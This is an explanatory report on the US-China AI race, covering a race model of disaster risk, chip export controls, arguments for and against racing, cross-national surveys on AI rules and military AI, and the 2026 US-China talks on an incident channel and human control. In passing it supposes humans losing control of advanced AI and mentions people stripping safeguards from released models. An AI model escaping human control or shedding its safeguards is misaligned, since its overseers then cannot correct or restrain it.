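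Hogarth did not welcome the trend he predicted, and hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good under an organisation somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power. In the meantime he wanted smaller countries to practise "AI patriotism" by building up their own industries, so that they would have a say in the rules. The race model suggests a drawback, which is that this could also bring more countries into the race. In the table, when teams are well informed and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

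*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) examines how nationalist AI policies affect trade. Some restrict data, such as European privacy law, which limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. This can put foreign developers at a disadvantage, although that isn't the law's purpose. Other policies subsidise computing power. The European Union reserves its "AI factories" for European users, and 17 Chinese cities promised vouchers to help start-ups rent time in state-run data centres.

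The United States went furthest, restricting exports of advanced chips to China from 2022 and pressing its allies to do the same. In 2024 it added limits on American investment in Chinese AI and on China's access to Americans' personal data. Aaronson could think of no other case in which one country had denied another so many components of a product. China responded by ordering state-owned companies in several industries to replace foreign software by 2027.

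Most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, and those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI. The policies may not be nationalist in the psychological sense. American officials said the chip controls were aimed at military uses, not at China's economic growth. Aaronson objects that the United States did not deny the same inputs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian. That suggests officials were mainly concerned about China as a rival, but it doesn't show whether they feared its army or disliked the thought of coming second.

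In the race model, chip controls could make disaster either less or more likely. Suppose they increase the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4. If China's enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 20%. If the controls also convince China that an American victory would be used against it, and its enmity rises to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises instead to 50%. Aaronson warns that such policies reduce trust between nations, which would raise enmity, but the article does not measure trust. It also cites research suggesting that export controls are often ineffective, in which case they could raise enmity without adding much to the lead.

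### Arguments against racing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how talk of a race affects domestic law and argues that politicians and companies present safety rules as helping the rival country. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI told the US government that state-level AI rules could undermine national security. Companies have an obvious interest in making this argument. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing already included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

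Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up AI regulation to stay ahead of rival countries. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation seriously delays development, and winning the race makes a country safer.

Abiri's evidence that leads don't last is mixed. On a site where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI. But those figures are old for this field, and users' preferences are weak evidence about military or scientific uses. If leads really are short, the race model implies more danger, because a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. Short leads also weaken the case for a leading country to regulate alone, since it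 would soon be overtaken if it slowed down.

Much therefore depends on how far rules slow developers down. Abiri points out that good procedures can save time. After American reforms gave drug regulators more money and fixed deadlines, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. In China, a security assessment held back Baidu's AI chatbot by roughly six months. This shows that Chinese developers do face rules, and that rules can cause long delays if leads last only months.

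Abiri argues that a country that wins the race without good security could quickly lose control of what it has built. Rivals could steal the model and remove its safeguards, as people have already removed them from openly released models.

Rendall and colleagues discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and the still more capable superintelligence that might follow. They see three dangers in a race to build such AI. The first is that the United States could lose. The second is war, because AI is harder to count than missiles, and each side might misjudge the other's strength or attack before the other gained a decisive advantage. They have some doubts about such an attack, since both sides have nuclear weapons and many leaders would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They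 think the worst danger is that people lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter who had won.

They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that it is. But Abiri describes Xi Jinping calling AI a strategic technology and urging officials to master advanced chips. China has also aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both accounts can be right, because a government can want the best AI industry without trying to build a machine that would let it dominate the world. Chinese leaders could decide to build such a machine, though, if they became convinced that the United States was trying to build one.

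### The case for staying ahead

People who want their country to win the race may be responding to a real threat. AI is useful for cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons, and a government that fell far behind might have to accept a rival's terms. Abiri, who opposes deregulation, agrees that AI poses real challenges for national security. If the danger is real, persuading people to stop using the word "race" would not remove it, and a country that held back alone would risk its rival pressing ahead.

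In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that being ahead in the race can also make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The United States could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

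The race model supports part of this argument. The leader's safety is *L*/*e*, so doubling the lead increases safety as much as halving enmity. But the leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, whereas a real government could use it to gain military power or profit. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would put alignment first. They add that China might attack before the United States could use its advantage, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. Aschenbrenner's plan also works only if the lead outlasts the slowdown, and Abiri's evidence on short leads makes that less likely.

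The argument about falling behind can lead to different policies. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries with different values. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that in September 2026 he called for slower development, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that a country should stay ahead but use part of its lead to give safety work more time.

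*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement about whether speed is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners, and that this is already happening in business. Kreps's proposal depends on transparency, which competitors have strong reasons to avoid. Transparency could also make the race less safe, because in the race model a leader drops its precautions when it knows a rival is close behind.

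Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks AGI is unlikely to make possible either a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against it. A country with nuclear weapons could then lose the race without being at the winner's mercy. If American and Chinese leaders believed this, they would have less reason to take extreme risks to win. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of a disarming first strike could still lead to war.

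Rivals can also help each other with safety while they compete. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans did not have to like or trust the Soviet government to want its missiles kept under control. China and the United States have a similar interest in each other's methods for controlling AI. But a government that cares about its lead might keep such methods secret if they would also make a rival's AI more powerful.

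## What citizens and governments have supported on international AI rules

In a survey of seven countries, people slightly preferred international rules on AI to national ones, but Americans and Chinese, whose countries lead in building AI, did not. The US and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Both said that people must stay in control of the technology, but they have announced no limits on what their companies may build.

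### Choosing between regulatory proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used the same kind of conjoint experiment as Bechtel and Scheve's study of climate treaties. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people from AI or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

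Safety mattered most to people choosing between pairs of proposals. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if its rules were international rather than national. The proposals in a pair often had the same aim, or were both national or both international, and that feature then couldn't affect the choice. When the proposals differed, these figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time and international rules about 53%. A majority would therefore probably choose a national safety law over an international agreement to promote innovation.

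| Country | Average agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Preferred level of rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | International |
| United States | 5.40 | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | International |
| India | 4.77 | International |

Chinese and American participants were among the most supportive of regulation, so they don't seem to object to rules as such. However, Chinese participants gave every proposal high ratings, which may just be how they use rating scales. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the Chinese and American participants' reluctance about international rules to public opinion on trade and the environment, which tends to reflect how well a country competes. The political scientists Stephen Chaudoin and Michael-David Mangini similarly argue that economic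 nationalists resist international rules on industries in which their country excels. Rules on advanced AI would bind American and Chinese companies more than those of any other country.

However, Germany, India and the United Kingdom are also among the top ten countries in the AI ranking that Lundgren and Tallberg use, and people there preferred international rules. A large AI industry is evidently not enough to turn the public against such rules, though ranking first or second might be. A simpler explanation for China is that people may trust their own government to regulate AI and see no need for anyone else to do it, since participants there had the strongest preference for rules written by governments rather than companies. In the United States, the lack of a clear preference could mean that most people don't mind either way, or that two groups with opposite views cancel each other out,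 as they did in Mutz and Kim's trade experiment.

The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare. A national law restrains only a country's own army, so even someone who cares only about fellow citizens has reason to want rules that restrain other armies too.

### What the internationalism question measures

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People who agreed preferred international AI rules more strongly than people who disagreed, but left-right ideology made no such difference.

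This does not necessarily show that people with a weaker national identity are more willing to share control of AI, because the question asks for an opinion about policy. A proud German may agree because Germany alone cannot restrain American or Chinese companies, and someone who hardly feels German may disagree because they think international organisations are slow and corrupt. The result is also nearly circular, like the nationalism scales that include foreign policy opinions, because people who accept international cooperation in general can be expected to accept it for AI.

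The result shows that general views about cooperation carry over to a fairly new technology. To learn about identity, researchers would have to compare people who hold the same views on sovereignty but identify with their nation to different degrees. The survey included a question on geographic identity, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not list it among the questions for comparing groups of participants.

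Some participants probably had no firm view on who should make the rules. Participants' preference for international rules was about 3 percentage points stronger on the last of the three topics than on the first, a difference as large as the average preference. About 39% of participants also failed a demanding attention test, although the results were much the same among those who passed. Participants were not told which countries would take part, what the rules would cost or who would check that others obeyed them. Climate surveys suggest that support can fall when people learn such details.

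### Opinion on military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Respondents lived in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. The uses differed in whether the AI would be involved in killing and in how much it could do without a person's approval. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI became more autonomous. People in all nine countries gave the least support to AI that uses lethal force entirely on its own.

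People who thought AI was beneficial in general were the most supportive of its military use. Support was also higher among hawkish people and, less predictably, among people who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of the people who saw greater risks regard military AI as a strategic necessity. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as risky preferred safety rules more strongly. Someone could want rules that bind everyone but also want their own army to have AI until such rules exist. If many people think this way, more fear of AI will not reliably lead to more cooperation. It could increase support for a treaty if negotiations are succeeding, but increase support for an arms race if they fail.

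Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as were Britons and Americans who trusted the United States. These associations seem to reflect a response to threats and confidence in one's own side more than a belief in national superiority. But an American who trusts the United States to use such weapons well may also think it is better than other countries, so that confidence is hard to separate from a belief in superiority.

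Neither survey tested whether mentioning China, or describing AI development as a race, changes what people want. An experiment could test this by describing AI treaties that differ only in the partner, the inspections and whether the participant's country would keep its lead. If people mainly fear cheating, inspections should raise their support, especially when the partner is China. If they want to be ahead for its own sake, they should dislike losing the lead even to a friendly country, and inspections should have little effect on their support. Yeung and Quek's trade experiment gives some reason to expect the lead would matter, but people may also care about a lead in AI for security reasons that hardly arise with soybeans or furniture.

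### The talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to resume talks on AI. On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States. Xi visited Washington that week. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments then agreed to hold another dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

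ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of this agreement, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for the far more capable systems that Rendall and colleagues have in mind. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government nevertheless went on using "AI".

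The September agreement left most of the practical questions open. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed several for the November round: what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents the governments should report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that there had been too little time in September to get to specifics. The commentary also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could start cooperating with China before the federal government did.

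On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

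Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue due that month took place. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin article by Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised talk of an AI race, still described the next round as set for November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the American government might count it as the promised exchange. Abiri thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

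### A promise about military AI

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries the state news agency's report, says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right, because governments often leave things out of their summaries. But the audience costs that might hold Trump to the agreement would be weaker for Xi if he has not made the promise in public. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military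 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

A ban on fully autonomous attacks should be fairly easy for both leaders to defend at home. It would prohibit the military use of AI that people in both countries supported least in the nine-country survey, while still allowing both countries to use AI for intelligence, planning and choosing targets. It also wouldn't change which country is ahead in the race, at least if neither was relying on such attacks to get ahead.

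### What each government says about leadership and control

American officials talk openly about staying ahead in AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Shenzhen summit, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

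Chinese officials prefer to speak of common interests. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks between China and the United States. In 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), another spokesperson responds to an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed and exclusive groups.

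| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (Bessent) | No country should divide AI along ideological lines or form exclusive groups (foreign ministry) |
| Human control | No major military operation without a person involved (Bessent) | AI must always remain under human control (Xi) |
| Global rules | Opposed, if they could control or stifle AI (Trump) | The United Nations should be the main channel (foreign ministry) |

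The Chinese position sounds closer to global identification, but it also serves China's interests. China cannot freely buy the best chips, so it benefits if others accept that AI belongs to everyone. In these statements, the government did not stress its ambition to lead the world in AI.

Two rival governments can both support "human control" of AI and remain rivals, because they don't have to agree on which humans should have control. They need each other's cooperation if they fear losing control to a machine, but a government that fears being controlled by foreigners with better machines may want to race, and can describe racing as keeping AI in the right hands.

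The governments' positions don't closely match what their citizens told Lundgren and Tallberg. Chinese participants preferred national rules even though their government says it wants the United Nations to lead, so they were not just repeating its position. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, but they clearly preferred safety to innovation. In Putnam's terms, this suggests that an American president could get a safety agreement approved at home. But the survey did not name China as a partner, and Congress and the AI companies would have more influence over the outcome than the average voter.

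### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get a wider group of countries to agree on principles. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in "We need to draw a line in the sand", says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

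The United States and China, both G20 members, have already endorsed human control in some form, so they could easily accept that part. The incident channel also gives them a start on disclosure. Independent checks would be much harder to accept, because outsiders would have to examine systems that companies and governments keep secret. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American support for anything binding unlikely for now.

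The proposal fits British opinion, since British participants wanted safety rules and preferred international ones. It also fits Britain's interests, because the most advanced AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, and Britain can influence them more through a common agreement than through its own laws. It doesn't require Britons to feel less British, and some may take pride in their country bringing other countries together, as many Canadians do in peacekeeping.

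Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Waiting avoids putting British companies under stricter rules than their competitors, but it may make foreign support for the compact harder to win. If foreign voters respond only to unconditional pledges, as they did on climate policy, a British law already in force might persuade them more than an offer to act together.

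### Why the results have been limited

At least four things could have kept the United States and China from agreeing on more: national feeling, distrust, the difficulty of verifying promises, and commercial interests. The talks provide little evidence about which matters most, because governments could be expected to start with an incident channel whatever the obstacle. Such a channel does not slow any company down, needs no inspectors and lets the leading country keep its lead.

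Commercial interests are a plausible reason why the US rejects AI regulation, though they cannot explain all of its policy. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese users can rent. The restrictions reduce American chipmakers' sales, so a government concerned only with their profits would not have imposed them. But American AI developers benefit when their Chinese competitors have less computing power, and they would also gain from Trump's resistance to rules that slow them down.

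Bessent gives distrust of China as the reason for the United States to stay ahead in AI. He says Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, and that the American lead is the best defence against them. China's behaviour is also consistent with distrust. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own supply. China might do this because it expects to be cut off, or because it wants a domestic chip industry.

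Trump rejects global rules that could stifle AI in general. Distrust of China alone would not explain this, because it should lead the United States to welcome global rules strong enough to restrain Chinese developers. He may want American companies to be free whatever China does, or he may doubt that anyone could enforce the rules on China.

That doubt would be reasonable, because nobody watching a missile strike from outside can tell whether a person chose the target. Jungherr and colleagues explain that a human who is formally part of a decision may have no real control over it. To have control, the person must understand what the system is doing and be able to step in, which is difficult under time pressure. An officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets in a day, with a few seconds for each, would satisfy a loosely worded agreement. Commanders might struggle to say how much control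 such an officer had, even in their own forces, so better relations between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to solve the problem.

The incident channel is also hard to verify, since a government could choose not to report an embarrassing failure. Leaders preoccupied with their nation's image might rather hide an AI accident than admit it to a rival, much as American collective narcissists tended to oppose COVID-19 testing. But security agencies also have a practical reason to keep quiet, because a report could reveal weaknesses in their country's systems to the other side.

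Otherwise there is little direct evidence that national feeling limited the talks. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership probably comes from a mixture of pride, fear and concern for American companies. A general dislike of working with foreigners cannot be the main reason, since the United States had just signed the supply-chain agreement with nine other countries. It is most reluctant to cooperate with the one country that might overtake it. Like the earlier chip controls, this fits both a wish to come first and fear of that rival.
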